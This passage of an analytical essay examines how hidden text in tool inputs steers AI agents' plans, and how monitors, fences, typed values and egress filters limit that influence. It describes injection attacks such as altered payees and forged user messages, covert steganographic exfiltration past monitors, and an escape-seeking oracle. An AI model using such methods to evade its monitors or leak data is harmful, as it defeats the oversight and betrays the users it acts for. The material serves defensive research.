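Governments had to decide decades ago how much flow to tolerate. The best-known answer is in the US Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book. According to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*, it first appeared in August 1983, and the Defense Department adopted it as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. Its guidance on covert channels uses rates:

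| Rate of the covert channel | The Orange Book's guidance |
| --- | --- |
| over 100 bits per second | high |
| over 0.1 bits per second | the system should be able to audit its use |
| under 1 bit per second | acceptable in most settings |

The ranges overlap, so a channel of half a bit per second is usually acceptable but still calls for auditing.

Now suppose an agent makes one payment every ten minutes and hidden text can determine which of eight payees receives it. That is 3 bits in 600 seconds, or 0.005 bits per second, a twentieth of the rate at which auditing begins. The text can still cause every payment to go to the wrong payee. If the agent pays one bill a month, the full 1,000 bits of a payment with a free account number, amount and memo average only 0.0004 bits per second.

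Rates make more sense for the threat the Orange Book addresses, a program that smuggles out large amounts of classified data. At one bit per second, a one-megabyte file takes about three months to leak, so slowing the channel protects most of the file. Slowing an agent that pays bills doesn't give comparable protection. If it paid half as often, the rate would halve, but each payment would be just as easy to misdirect.

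### Short messages that matter

Some secrets are also short. A 128-bit encryption key takes about 21 minutes to leak at 0.1 bits per second, and whoever receives it may be able to read everything it protects. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, argued that capacity alone is not enough to judge how dangerous a channel is. They proposed adding a small message criterion, which considers how long a message is, how quickly it can get through and how reliably it arrives. A designer decides which short messages would be intolerable to leak and checks whether the channel can deliver them.

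An extreme case shows why capacity can miss them. Suppose the first bit sent through a channel takes one second and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 seconds, so the average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, and the capacity in bits per second is zero. Yet the first 11 bits, enough to choose one of 2,048 accounts, arrive within 35 minutes.

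For the electricity bill, a designer might rule out a 3-bit message that arrives before the payment goes out and takes effect at least once in a hundred attempts. The agent that reads the bill and pays one of eight accounts fails this test, although it is far below every threshold in the Orange Book.

*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* distinguishes systems that fail only when information leaks continuously at a high enough rate from systems that fail as soon as a small, fixed amount gets through. The survey challenges Shannon capacity as the standard measure for covert channels partly because of this distinction. An agent that makes payments belongs to the second group.

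Averages can mislead in another way. Smith compares two programs that each handle a random secret, which can be a 64-bit number:

| Program | Average leak | Chance of guessing the secret in one try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| reveals the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8, otherwise almost nothing | 8.2 bits | at least 1 in 8 |
| always reveals the last 9 binary digits | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |

The second program is slightly worse by Shannon's measure, although the first is obviously more dangerous. Smith instead measures the harm directly, by converting the probability that an adversary guesses the secret in one try into bits. The first program leaks about 61 bits on this scale.

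The remedy works because every correct guess of the secret does the same damage. Even so, Smith finds cases where his measure gives almost the same score to two programs that pose different threats, and he doubts that a single number can capture a range of complicated threats. The harm from plans is even harder to measure, because one wrong plan may lose nine cents and another may lose everything in the account. A measure based only on the number of plans, or only on their probabilities, can't reflect that difference.

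### The approved set

Harm depends on which plans get through. The approved set for a request is the set of all plans that the monitor would accept for it. Write S for this set, R for the set of plans that some hidden text could get the planner to propose, and h(p) for the harm done by plan p. A stranger can bring about only the plans that are in both sets, so

most bits the stranger controls = log₂ |S ∩ R|

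worst-case harm = the largest h(p) for any p in S ∩ R

The first line depends on how many plans the overlap contains, and the second depends only on its most harmful member. They can easily move in opposite directions:

| Plans that hidden text can get approved | Bits | Worst outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the correct payment, with any 140-character memo | about 920 | a strange line on a bank statement |
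| any amount up to 10,000 euros, to the electricity company | about 20 | an overpayment that the company should refund |
| 80 euros to any of eight accounts | 3 | 80 euros lost |
| the correct payment, or the user's entire savings to a stranger | 1 | the savings lost |

The worst case matters because the attacker chooses the text, and an attacker who wants a terrible plan will look for text that produces it. If the text arose by accident, an average over the set of plans might be reasonable, since one terrible plan among a million harmless ones would rarely come up.

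If S ∩ R contains a single plan, hidden text has zero bits of influence, and any harm that plan does isn't the result of steering. Smith calls the equivalent result for secrets, that zero leakage means noninterference, only a first step, because a useful theory must also show that differences between nonzero values are meaningful. For plans, those differences mean very little. Removing plans from the approved set can never make the worst case worse, but it improves the worst case only if the most harmful plan is removed. For example, requiring a fixed memo could reduce the electricity payment from 1,000 bits to 80 without making it any less useful to a thief.

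A monitor built on a language model may accept a plan once and reject the same plan later, so its approved set has no sharp boundary. The attacker then cares about the probability of approval multiplied by the harm. If the monitor accepts a misdirected 80-euro payment 90% of the time, the expected loss per attempt is 72 euros. If it accepts a misdirected 10,000-euro payment only 1% of the time, the expected loss is 100 euros. The second error is rarer but has the larger expected loss, while a test that counts only the share of bad plans caught would rate the first as worse.

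A series of k plans can carry at most k times the bound on bits for one plan, but its worst-case harm can be much more than k times the worst case for one. For example, an agent might first make a folder public, which is reasonable for a folder of holiday photos, and later move the user's tax records into it, which looks like routine tidying. A monitor that judges each action alone, as Chrome's does, could accept both.

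When the monitor is a fixed rule, such as an exact match with the account and amount in the request, an engineer can list the approved set and find its most harmful member. When the monitor is a language model, nobody can list the whole set, and tests find only some of its members. Tests can therefore put a lower limit on how harmful the worst member is, but not an upper limit. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode let through 11% of dangerous commands, so its approved sets had some very harmful members, whether or not hidden text could have led a planner to propose them.

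## Which routes can be closed or capped, and at what cost?

Designers can close or cap most of the routes by which hidden text influences a plan. Restricting the order of steps, the wording of errors and the timing of calls does fairly little to hinder an honest agent, which rarely needs much freedom there. Closing off the choice of tool limits the agent more, because the planner has to commit to its actions before it reads the text. Free text is the hardest case, because an email is useful for its content and a stranger can alter that content.

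### Fixing the plan before reading

If a planner writes its program before reading anything untrusted, hidden text can't add actions to the program, but only some tasks allow this. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) calls a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the tools return. "Send my three latest emails to a colleague" is data independent as long as the planner can refer to the emails without reading them.

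Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent called FIDES that allows this. FIDES stores an untrusted tool result in a named variable and gives the planner only the name. The planner writes a call that sends "the contents of variable 1", and the software inserts the contents when the call runs.

The task "Do everything that's due today on my to-do list" is data dependent because the list's contents determine which tool calls are needed. The planner has to open the variable that holds the list, and from then on FIDES treats everything the planner writes as untrusted and blocks consequential calls.

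The electricity bill is an intermediate case, because the program doesn't depend on the bill but the payee does. The designer has to decide which tool arguments may be untrusted. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a messaging tool requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message. A payment tool that similarly required a trusted payee would block this payment.

The variables themselves reduce task completion only slightly. On AgentDojo, with the policy checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent. With the checks on, it stopped every injection in the benchmark. Running on GPT-4o, it also completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent, which can no longer use consequential tools once it reads something untrusted.

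### Revoking tools at the first untrusted read

Another approach is to take dangerous tools away from the agent when it starts reading untrusted text. Dongol proved what this achieves for agents that follow a plan fixed in advance. In these agents, a language model does parts of the work, such as summarizing an email, and may obey an instruction in the email by making a call that isn't in the plan.

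Dongol compares such an agent with a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but has a model that never obeys untrusted text. The comparison is about secrets. Suppose an attacker sends the same text to two runs of an agent, and the runs differ only in the user's secrets. If the attacker observes something different in the two runs, that pair of secrets leaks. An agent is relatively secure if

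every pair of secrets that leaks from the agent also leaks from the reference agent

although the attacker may need a different text to make the reference agent leak it.

For example, a user might authorize an assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that makes the assistant send the calendar doesn't violate relative security, because the attacker could have got it by requesting a meeting. An injection that makes the assistant also send a private reset code does violate it, because no email can make the reference agent reveal the code.

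Dongol calls the withdrawal of tools a fence. According to the fence theorem, an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if at the first untrusted read the monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could call. The proof matches the real agent with a reference agent step by step. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor silently denies it and the reference agent waits. Every other step is the same in both. The proof assistant Isabelle checked this and the paper's other proofs, which run to about 31,600 lines and were written with help from Claude Code.

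Dongol also worked out verdicts for 25 small test agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and for the other six the verdict depends on further assumptions, such as whether the attacker can see refusals. Most of the ten are secure only against the particular attack in the test. Several of the tests compare designs that look almost the same:

| Design | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plan gives up the sending tool before the first untrusted read | secure | the monitor denies every injected message |
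| The plan gives it up after reading the email | leaks | an injected message can go out first |
| The user approves one use of the sending tool | leaks | an injected message can use up the approval |
| The user approves the exact message | secure, unless the attacker can time messages | an injected message can only repeat the approved one |
| The agent may send one message, and sends it before reading | secure | no messages are left for an injection |
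| The agent may send one message, and reads first | leaks | an injection can send its message first |

The two rows on approval are directly relevant to input-blind monitors. If a monitor approves "sending an email" in general, an injected call can use that permission, so the monitor should approve the exact call, as Claude Code's monitor does.

The theorem is narrower than its short statement suggests. It assumes that each injection is a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, which rules out a model whose obedience depends on a secret it has read. It also only compares runs in which the attacker receives equally many messages between reads, so it doesn't cover secrets leaked through the number of messages. Dongol excludes side channels, systems of several agents and any bound in bits. The theorem also doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every call, because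 they have no fixed plan to compare with. These include ordinary browsing and coding agents, which choose each action after reading the result of the last one.

For steering, the theorem's most important exclusion is hijacking that reveals no secrets, such as altering an account number to send the user's money to a thief.

A fence around the payment tool would also keep the agent from completing this task, because it has to use that tool to pay the bill after reading it. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, since the reference agent loses the tool as well, so a monitor that denied every call would pass the test.

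Dongol's session fence restricts the agent less. It gives the tools back once the software has erased everything the model has read, but values already extracted stay in memory. The agent could read the bill, save the account number, start a fresh session and pay. An instruction on the bill could no longer add a second transfer, but a false account number would still be in memory, and the agent would pay it.

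### Short lists and typed values

When a value has to come from untrusted text, a designer can limit what it can be. Choosing a payee from a list of eight gives the text 3 bits of control, compared with about 60 for an unrestricted account number.

FIDES tracks these limits in software. When the planner needs a fact from an untrusted variable, it asks a quarantined model and specifies the type of the answer. The software prevents the model from returning any other type. FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry, with a yes-or-no value at the bottom, a choice from a fixed list above it, and free text at the top. It adds the type to the label that records where the value came from. A designer can then make an exception for small types, such as letting an untrusted yes-or-no value affect a consequential action because it carries at most one bit from the text.

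Garby and colleagues point out that the tests of FIDES never used this exception, so its benchmark results don't show how much the exception helps or hurts. They also object that nobody can tell from a run whether a value that got through was a harmless exception or a real leak.

The type also doesn't record how many answers went into a value. Under Costa and colleagues' rule for combining labels, the result of combining two yes-or-no values is still labelled yes-or-no, although it may depend on two bits of information from untrusted text. Sixty such answers can specify any 18-digit account number. A designer who relies on the exception would have to add up the bits as well as check the type.

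In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) addressed the same problem for a much more dangerous sender. Their oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its designers believe are safe. One way to make the list is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers.

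Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that safe answers can combine into a dangerous one. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. The designers could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest, but the two might each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend splitting a question only if people can verify each part before asking for the next. An agent's designer could follow this rule by checking the payee against past payments before the agent extracts an amount. The rule wouldn't help with an account number extracted one digit at a time, since nobody can verify a single digit.

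Short answers protect people from an oracle because a few bits are unlikely to be enough to talk anyone into releasing it. They offer less protection for payments, because the choice of payee itself does the damage. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those where giving an answer makes it come true. Every payment is like this, since the account named in the plan gets the money. The safety of a list of payees therefore depends on who is on it, and a list of companies the user has paid before is fairly safe.

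The drawback is that a new supplier won't be on the list, so the user has to handle the first bill. A limit on the payment amount has a similar drawback, because an unusually high winter bill could exceed it and need the user's approval. Lowering the maximum from 10,000 euros to 200 only reduces the information the amount can carry from about 20 bits to about 14, but it cuts the largest possible loss by 98%.

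### Order, repetition and errors

Several other routes carry only a few bits each, and ordinary software can limit them without understanding the plan:

| Route | Means | What remains | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order of n independent steps | sort them by a fixed rule | 0 bits, down from log₂ n! | the software has to know which steps depend on each other |
| Format of arguments | one standard spelling, spacing and order of fields | 0 bits from the format | very little |
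| Number of repetitions | a cap of k | log₂(k + 1) bits | long jobs stop early |
| Errors | report only "ok" or "failed" | 1 bit per call | the planner can't see what went wrong |
| Retries | at most r attempts, ending at the first approval | log₂(r + 1) bits from the verdicts | some honest mistakes go uncorrected |
| Number of requests an outsider can count | one bulk request | 0 bits from the count | one bad item can hold up the whole batch |

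Tallam and Miller propose the loop caps, the bulk requests and the fixed error types but haven't tested them. They designed all three to protect secrets, and some work better than others against steering.

A cap on repetitions can greatly reduce the possible loss even if it leaves the text with a few bits of control. If each repetition is an 80-euro payment, lowering the cap from 1,000 to 10 cuts the largest possible loss from 80,000 euros to 800, while the text's control only falls from about 10 bits to 3.5. Tallam and Miller also suggest asking the user to confirm any action inside a loop whose length depends on a secret. The same rule would make sense for a loop whose length depends on a web page.

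A bulk request hides the number of calls from a website's access log, but the monitor can still count the items in the batch. The monitor can also judge related actions together, so it would have a better chance of noticing that the agent has made a folder public and is about to move tax records into it. But the agent has to plan the whole batch in advance, so no step can depend on the result of an earlier one.

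Retries are harmless until the planner has read something untrusted. An agent can therefore fix most of its mistakes on fake data, as Garby and colleagues' agent does, and then be limited to one or two attempts.

Costa and colleagues deliberately leave some of these routes open. FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an outsider could infer from which tools the agent calls. They argue that full noninterference would effectively forbid any publicly visible call after the agent has read something secret.

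### Timing

Timing is easy to hide from the monitor. It matters more when an outsider can observe it, because a hijacked planner could signal secrets to a website's owner through the gaps between its requests.

The most reliable remedy is to release requests at fixed times, such as one a minute. The gaps between requests then carry no information, as long as the software sends a dummy whenever no real request is ready. However, every request has to wait. Random delays slow requests less but are less reliable. According to *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015), added noise controls timing channels only for specific workloads, and researchers have built channels that work despite it.

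*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a compromise in which a mitigator sits between a program and the outside world and predicts when each output will be ready. It holds early outputs until the predicted time, so the timing reveals almost nothing as long as the predictions are right. If an output is late, an observer learns that the prediction failed, and the mitigator switches to a slower schedule.

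The leak stays small because failures become rare. Suppose each failure doubles the predicted wait. Then only about log₂ T failures can fit into a running time of T, and an observer learns only which of the outputs they happened at. For a program that handles one type of request and produces M outputs, a formula from Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, gives

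bits leaked ≤ log₂(M + 1) × (log₂(T + 1) + 1)

If the program produces one output per unit of time, the bound is about 417 bits after a million outputs and about 924 after a billion. The bound slightly more than doubles when the program runs a thousand times as long. This growth is called polylogarithmic because it depends on a power of the logarithm of the running time T. Without the mitigator, a program that signalled one bit with each output would leak a million bits over a million outputs.

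Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this on web traffic, using a page that takes 49 requests to load. When they made separate predictions for seven types of request, the page took about 30% longer to load, and the bound was under 850 bits for 100,000 requests. With two types, the bound was lower but loading took almost three times as long.

Even 850 bits can hold six 128-bit encryption keys, so the small message criterion could still rule this out. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* adds that real workloads are hard to predict, and that a mitigator can't distinguish variations that depend on a secret from harmless ones, so it delays both. Agents are probably a hard case, since a shell command may take a second or an hour.

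### A filter for outgoing messages

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter that combines many of these measures and is part of software made by Metere's company. The filter is designed for cases where an attacker has already taken over the agent and wants it to send an accomplice secrets hidden in ordinary messages to a permitted destination.

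Text passes through ten stages. The first standardizes it by removing invisible characters, replacing look-alike letters from other alphabets and sorting the fields of structured data. Later stages block passwords and other credentials, estimate how much hidden data a message could hold, and standardize punctuation, synonyms and grammar. An optional stage uses a language model to rephrase the whole message. The last stages control when and how often messages go out.

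For each destination, the filter also keeps a budget of hidden bits that refills at a set rate. It subtracts the maximum number of bits each message could be hiding. Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, uses 64 characters, so a block of n characters can hide up to 6n bits. When the budget runs out, the filter delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

Metere tested the filter with fifteen encoders, each of which hides random bits in text, timing, images or sound, and with decoders that try to recover them. The residual capacity is the mutual information between the bits that went in and the bits that came out:

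| Where the encoder hides bits | Left open by default | Left open with every stage enforcing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| invisible characters, look-alike letters, order of fields | none | none |
| spacing, punctuation, synonyms, base64 | all of it | none |
| gaps between messages | no default figure | none |

Fourteen of the fifteen encoders ended at zero bits. The other hides bits in an image's average brightness, which the filter can't standardize without making dark and light charts look the same. The filter instead rounds the brightness to one of eight levels, which leaves up to 3 bits per image.

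The zeros are limited evidence, because Metere wrote both the filter and the fifteen encoders, and an attacker could use a different encoder. The default settings also leave four of the text channels fully open, although the filter flagged every message that used them. Metere chose these defaults because the stricter stages can damage legitimate messages, such as long blocks of code or formatted tables. The strictest timing setting makes users wait.

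Metere also concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. No filter can remove this bit while the agent is free to decide whether to act. Likewise, if hidden text can determine whether the planner proposes anything, it can always convey one bit to the monitor.

Much of the filter is irrelevant to steering, because a monitor doesn't decode hidden signals. The first stage is still worth having, because language models can read some characters that people can't see. Without it, an instruction could reach the monitor inside an argument that looks normal to a person. The budget is much less useful. A false account number takes as many bits as the correct one, so a budget that allows the correct payment also allows the false one.

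### Free text

Free text is hard to close or cap because so many messages are acceptable. In 1984, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only through a warden, who reads every message and refuses to deliver anything suspicious, so they have to hide the plan in messages that look innocent. In a simple scheme, a sentence with an even number of words could stand for 0 and one with an odd number for 1. Simmons's solution hid the plan in the digital signatures the prisoners would use to prove that the warden hadn't altered their messages.

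Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn proved in 2002 that a warden can't catch every such scheme by reading carefully. They assumed that the prisoners share a secret key, that the sender can draw on a supply of ordinary messages, and that these messages vary enough that no single one is too predictable. The sender can then choose an ordinary message that the key translates into the intended bit. Without the key, telling these messages from any others would require breaking a standard kind of cryptography, which researchers believe is infeasible. Each message may carry very little, but the result covers any channel with enough variation, including email.

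If a hijacked planner shares a key with an outsider, it can use the key to hide secrets in an outgoing email, and an input-blind monitor can't detect them, however capable it is. Reading the untrusted text might help, because the planner may have got the key from it.

The warden in this result only reads. One who rewrites every message can do better, because rewriting destroys information carried by the choice of words. Suppose the warden reduces all messages with the same meaning to a single wording, and hidden text can get the planner to write messages with N different meanings. Then

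bits left after rewriting ≤ log₂ N

Metere tested a simple version of this, rule-based rewriting, on four encoders that hide bits in the choice of synonyms, contractions, and active or passive sentences. Without rewriting, the decoders recovered the bits almost perfectly. With it, they were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing.

Rewriting the text with a language model should remove more, though Metere didn't measure this. It takes time and money, and it adds another model that an injection could target, since the rewriter reads text a stranger may have written. Some text, such as a quotation or a contract, also can't be reworded.

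The larger problem is that good rewriting preserves meaning, and the meaning may be what shapes the plan. Suppose the assistant that emails today's schedule to the boss lists five meetings, each of which can start at any of 20 times. The times alone carry about 22 bits, all of which survive rewriting. Someone who moves one meeting in the calendar gets the wrong time into the email, however the rewriter words it. A rewriter that changed the times would also introduce errors when nobody had tampered with the calendar.

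A designer can do without free text for some tasks. The user can set the memo on a payment, or a template can supply it. If the template is "Electricity" followed by a month, the memo can carry only log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits instead of 920. But few people would want an assistant that could write emails only from templates.

A designer could also keep the text but show the monitor only a variable's name in its place, as FIDES does with its planner. The monitor would then review a call that sends "the contents of variable 1" to the boss, and text in the email couldn't directly influence that review. The monitor also couldn't notice stolen data in the email, but FIDES partially makes up for this by labeling each piece of data with the people allowed to read it and blocking its release to anyone else. This check wouldn't stop an email with the wrong meeting time from reaching the boss, because the boss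 is allowed to read the schedule.

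## Can a monitor tell from the plan alone that it was steered?

A monitor can tell only if steering produced a plan that honest text would rarely lead to, because it sees just one plan and can't compare it with the plan the planner would have made without the steering. It would miss an altered account number on an electricity bill, since an honest bill would also lead to a plan to pay the account listed.

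### A claim about two runs

Write X for the text that the planner read and X₀ for an honest version of the same text. X steered the planner only if

π(U, X) ≠ π(U, X₀)

The monitor receives the plan on the left. The planner never read X₀, so it never produced the plan on the right. *ActGuard* (2026) describes a defence that audits each action before it runs. It starts from the same difficulty, which is that a defence needs some reference for how the agent should behave to tell legitimate planning from a deviation that an injection caused.

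Computer scientists have a general theory of claims like this. They call the record of one run a trace. A trace property is a rule that each trace passes or fails by itself, such as a ban on writing to the network after reading a file. Anyone can check that rule by reading a single log. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, define a second kind of rule, which applies to the whole set of traces that a system can produce. If T is that set, then

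T satisfies a trace property A if every trace in T belongs to A

T satisfies a hyperproperty H if T itself is one of the sets in H

A limit on a system's average response time over all its runs is a hyperproperty, because one slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough. Noninterference is also a hyperproperty, because it compares each trace with the trace that remains after the secret commands are removed. Clarkson and Schneider found that every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty and not a trace property.

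Two traces are often enough to show a violation. Suppose someone runs an agent on two bills that differ only in the account number. If the agent is deterministic and the two plans differ, the bill influenced the plan, and nothing later can undo that evidence. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule a 2-safety property if every violation shows up in at most two traces. Programmers can check such rules by joining a program to a copy of itself and testing whether the two copies' outputs agree. For an agent, that would mean running the planner twice.

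Showing that there was no influence is harder. In *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) point out that a monitor can't know whether it has seen every run a system might produce. Some rules require each run to have a matching partner, and for many of these a monitor can't even detect a violation, because the partner might be a run it hasn't seen yet. They therefore let the monitor analyse the system's code as well as its runs. That worked for the ordinary programs they tested, but nobody can analyse a language model this way.

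### What a monitor of one run can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what a mechanism can enforce if it watches a single run and stops that run when it is about to break a rule. The mechanism has no information about other possible runs, so it has to test each run in isolation. Any policy it enforces must therefore have the form

for every run σ of the system, test(σ) = pass

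A monitor that sees only one run can enforce only trace properties, which are policies that each run satisfies or violates on its own. It also can't wait to see how the run turns out, so a violation must be visible at some definite point. Information flow is not a trace property, and Schneider concludes that no such monitor can enforce exactly that policy.

An input-blind monitor has less information than Schneider's mechanism because it doesn't receive the tool outputs. For a given request, it can only accept the plans in its approved set and refuse the rest. Reading the hidden text would allow finer tests, but the monitor would still observe only one run.

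Schneider's result doesn't apply to compilers and theorem provers, which reason about all of a program's runs at once, so the computer-checked proofs about LLMbda and about revoking tools could establish facts that no monitor can check while an agent is working. Dongol's relative security, for example, compares a pair of runs of the real agent with a pair of runs of the reference agent.

A monitor that removes runs can never break a trace property, but it can break a hyperproperty such as noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, but removing every run except those that output the secret makes the program reveal it.

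A monitor that reads an agent's input could itself give that input influence over what the agent does. Suppose a planner ignored a bill and picked one of eight accounts to pay at random. If the monitor read the bill and approved only the account listed on it, the bill would determine who gets paid. An input-blind monitor can't create influence this way because it can't compare the plan with the bill.

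### Approving exactly one plan

A monitor can still prevent influence by enforcing a stricter rule than noninterference. As Schneider notes, mechanisms that claim to stop information flow do just this. The simplest such rule is to approve exactly one plan for each request. Write f(U) for that plan, which depends only on the user's request, and E for what the agent ends up doing. Then

E = f(U) if P = f(U)

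E = refusal otherwise

Hidden text can't change a plan that runs, because only f(U) can run. This holds only if a refusal also has a fixed outcome, such as ending the task with a standard message. If the planner could instead explain itself to the user and ask for permission, the hidden text could shape the explanation.

Hidden text can still cause a refusal by getting the planner to propose something else, so it controls one bit, whether the payment happens. The software could prevent this by running f(U) regardless of what the planner proposed, but then the planner would be unnecessary.

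The rule suits a request like "send 500 euros to this account", which specifies every value. But even there, it refuses harmless variations, such as checking the balance first. Schneider warns that a stricter policy may forbid runs that do nothing wrong.

With "pay my latest electricity bill", the rule fails because the request doesn't determine one correct plan. The bill might name account 5 because the company has changed banks, or because a thief who owns account 5 has altered a bill that named account 3. The request and the plan are the same in both cases.

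*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* presents a proof based on pairs of situations like this. A decision-maker that can't distinguish them must approve the action with the same probability a in both, so

chance of blocking the honest payment + chance of approving the theft = (1 − a) + a = 1

The two error rates always add up to 100%, so a designer can lower one only by raising the other. The proof concerns an agent that reads the text and has some way to check claims, so it also applies to an input-blind monitor, which has less information. The proof doesn't show that every task has such a pair, since that depends on what the decision-maker can verify.

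### A limit for every monitor

Most steered plans aren't perfect copies of honest ones, so a monitor may have some statistical evidence. Fix the request, and write H(p) for the probability that the planner proposes plan p after reading honest text, and S(p) for the probability after reading text that steers it. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which the LLMbda theorem also used, is

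TV = ½ Σ |S(p) − H(p)|

where the sum is over all plans. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no plan in common. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that S and H give to any one set of plans.

Now let B be the set of plans that a monitor blocks. Its detection rate is S(B) and its false-alarm rate is H(B), so

detection rate − false-alarm rate = S(B) − H(B) ≤ TV

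A monitor that sometimes decides at random is a mixture of monitors that each block a fixed set of plans, so the limit holds for it too. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) connect this limit to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests. Xu's *The Oversight Gap* (2026) applies it to AI monitors that read a single transcript. The best possible monitor blocks exactly the plans that are more likely under steering than under honest text.

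The limit doesn't depend on how capable the monitor is. If TV is 0.2 and the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of honest plans (the rate in Anthropic's first test of auto mode), it can catch at most 20.4% of steered plans.

In the eight-payee example, suppose the company's account and the thief's are two different accounts picked at random from the eight, and the monitor doesn't know which is which. Each account then has a 1/8 chance of receiving the payment, whether the bill is honest or altered. The two distributions are identical, so TV is 0 and the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. A monitor that blocks three of the eight accounts catches 37.5% of thefts but also blocks 37.5% of honest payments. One with a 0.4% false-alarm rate catches only 0.4% of thefts.

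Of course, in any actual theft the thief owns a particular account. The monitor's problem is that it doesn't know which, and the distance changes as soon as it learns something:

| What the monitor knows | TV | Best rule | Thefts caught | Honest payments blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing about who owns which account | 0 | none beats guessing | same as the next column | any rate the designer chooses |
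| which account is the thief's | 1 | block that account | 100% | 0% |
| which account 99% of the company's honest bills name | 0.99 | block the other seven | 100% | 1% |

The third row is the earlier rule of paying only the usual account. It assumes that the thief owns one of the other seven.

Xu warns against confusing this statistical limit with the logical one. The logical limit is that almost any plan could have come from honest text, so a single plan hardly ever proves steering. An honest supplier might want a deposit in cryptocurrency, but this is rare, so a monitor that blocks such payments could be right nearly every time.

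### Nine models at the limit

Xu tested how close language models come to the limit. In the test, a user asks an assistant for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states one. The monitor must decide whether the detail is the user's own or leaked from another customer's records. For each of 40 kinds of detail, the software drew two different values at random from a pool of four and assigned one to each customer. The setup is the same as in the eight-payee example, but with a smaller pool, and TV is exactly 0.

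Nine models averaged 50.5% on a score that averages the share of leaks blocked and the share of honest answers approved. Guessing would score 50%. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all old by now, but a newer one could do no better. Scores also stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% as Xu lengthened the transcript from 2 turns to 64.

The models still scored 50.4% when told to imagine a second run and compare it with the first. The value they imagined matched the true one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick from the pool. They mostly repeated the value they had already seen. So a monitor can't recover the missing plan by imagining what the planner would otherwise have done, at least when nothing it can see points to the answer.

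The models couldn't verify these cases, but when Xu let them say so, they did only 12.6% of the time. Otherwise, each tended to err in one direction. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of honest answers. Testing only on leaks would make Claude Sonnet 4 look like an excellent monitor.

Xu then made the leaks visible by replacing the leaked value with one of the wrong kind, such as a blood type where the address should be. TV was now 1, and a 20-line program caught every leak without a false alarm, but the models averaged only 60.9%. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was of the right kind raised seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%, but did nothing when TV was 0. Real monitors may therefore fall well short of the limit, and better instructions can only narrow that gap. Current models would probably do better on the visible leaks.

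In an earlier version of the test, Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand, and they passed a check by two leading models that no single answer gave the leak away. But the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs where such a comparison made sense, so a monitor could score well without understanding anything. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings. A test of payment monitors could easily have the same flaw if it gave the thieves odd-looking names or round amounts, since real thieves would have no reason to provide such clues.

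### When the plan gives steering away

A monitor can detect steering when the attacker's goal requires a plan that the request couldn't justify. If a user asks an agent to fix a bug, honest files almost never lead it to send passwords to an unknown address. Such plans have almost no probability under H, so a monitor can block them all and rarely block an honest plan. *PlanGuard* applies a blunt version of this idea by blocking any tool that is missing from a plan made from the request alone.

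An input-blind monitor may even have an advantage over the planner here. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* describes 150 scenarios in which a user authorizes an email assistant only to read, for instance by asking for a summary. An attacking model wrote emails to make the assistant send a message anyway. With up to 15 attempts in each of three runs, it succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, most often by forging an earlier message from the user, which the assistant then treated as the user's own instruction.

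A monitor that never saw the forged message would have a request for a summary and a plan that sends an email. The researchers didn't test such a monitor, but the mismatch is very clear. There would be no mismatch if the user had instead asked the assistant to confirm receipt of finalized contracts, because sending email would be part of the job. Neither the request nor the plan would show whether a particular contract is final.

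The attacker also chooses which plan to aim for. A monitor that reliably blocks odd plans gives attackers a reason to look for plausible ones, which brings S closer to H. Blocking odd plans is still useful, because for many requests it rules out goals like stealing passwords. But a high catch rate on odd plans is weak evidence of how well the monitor catches the plausible ones that remain.

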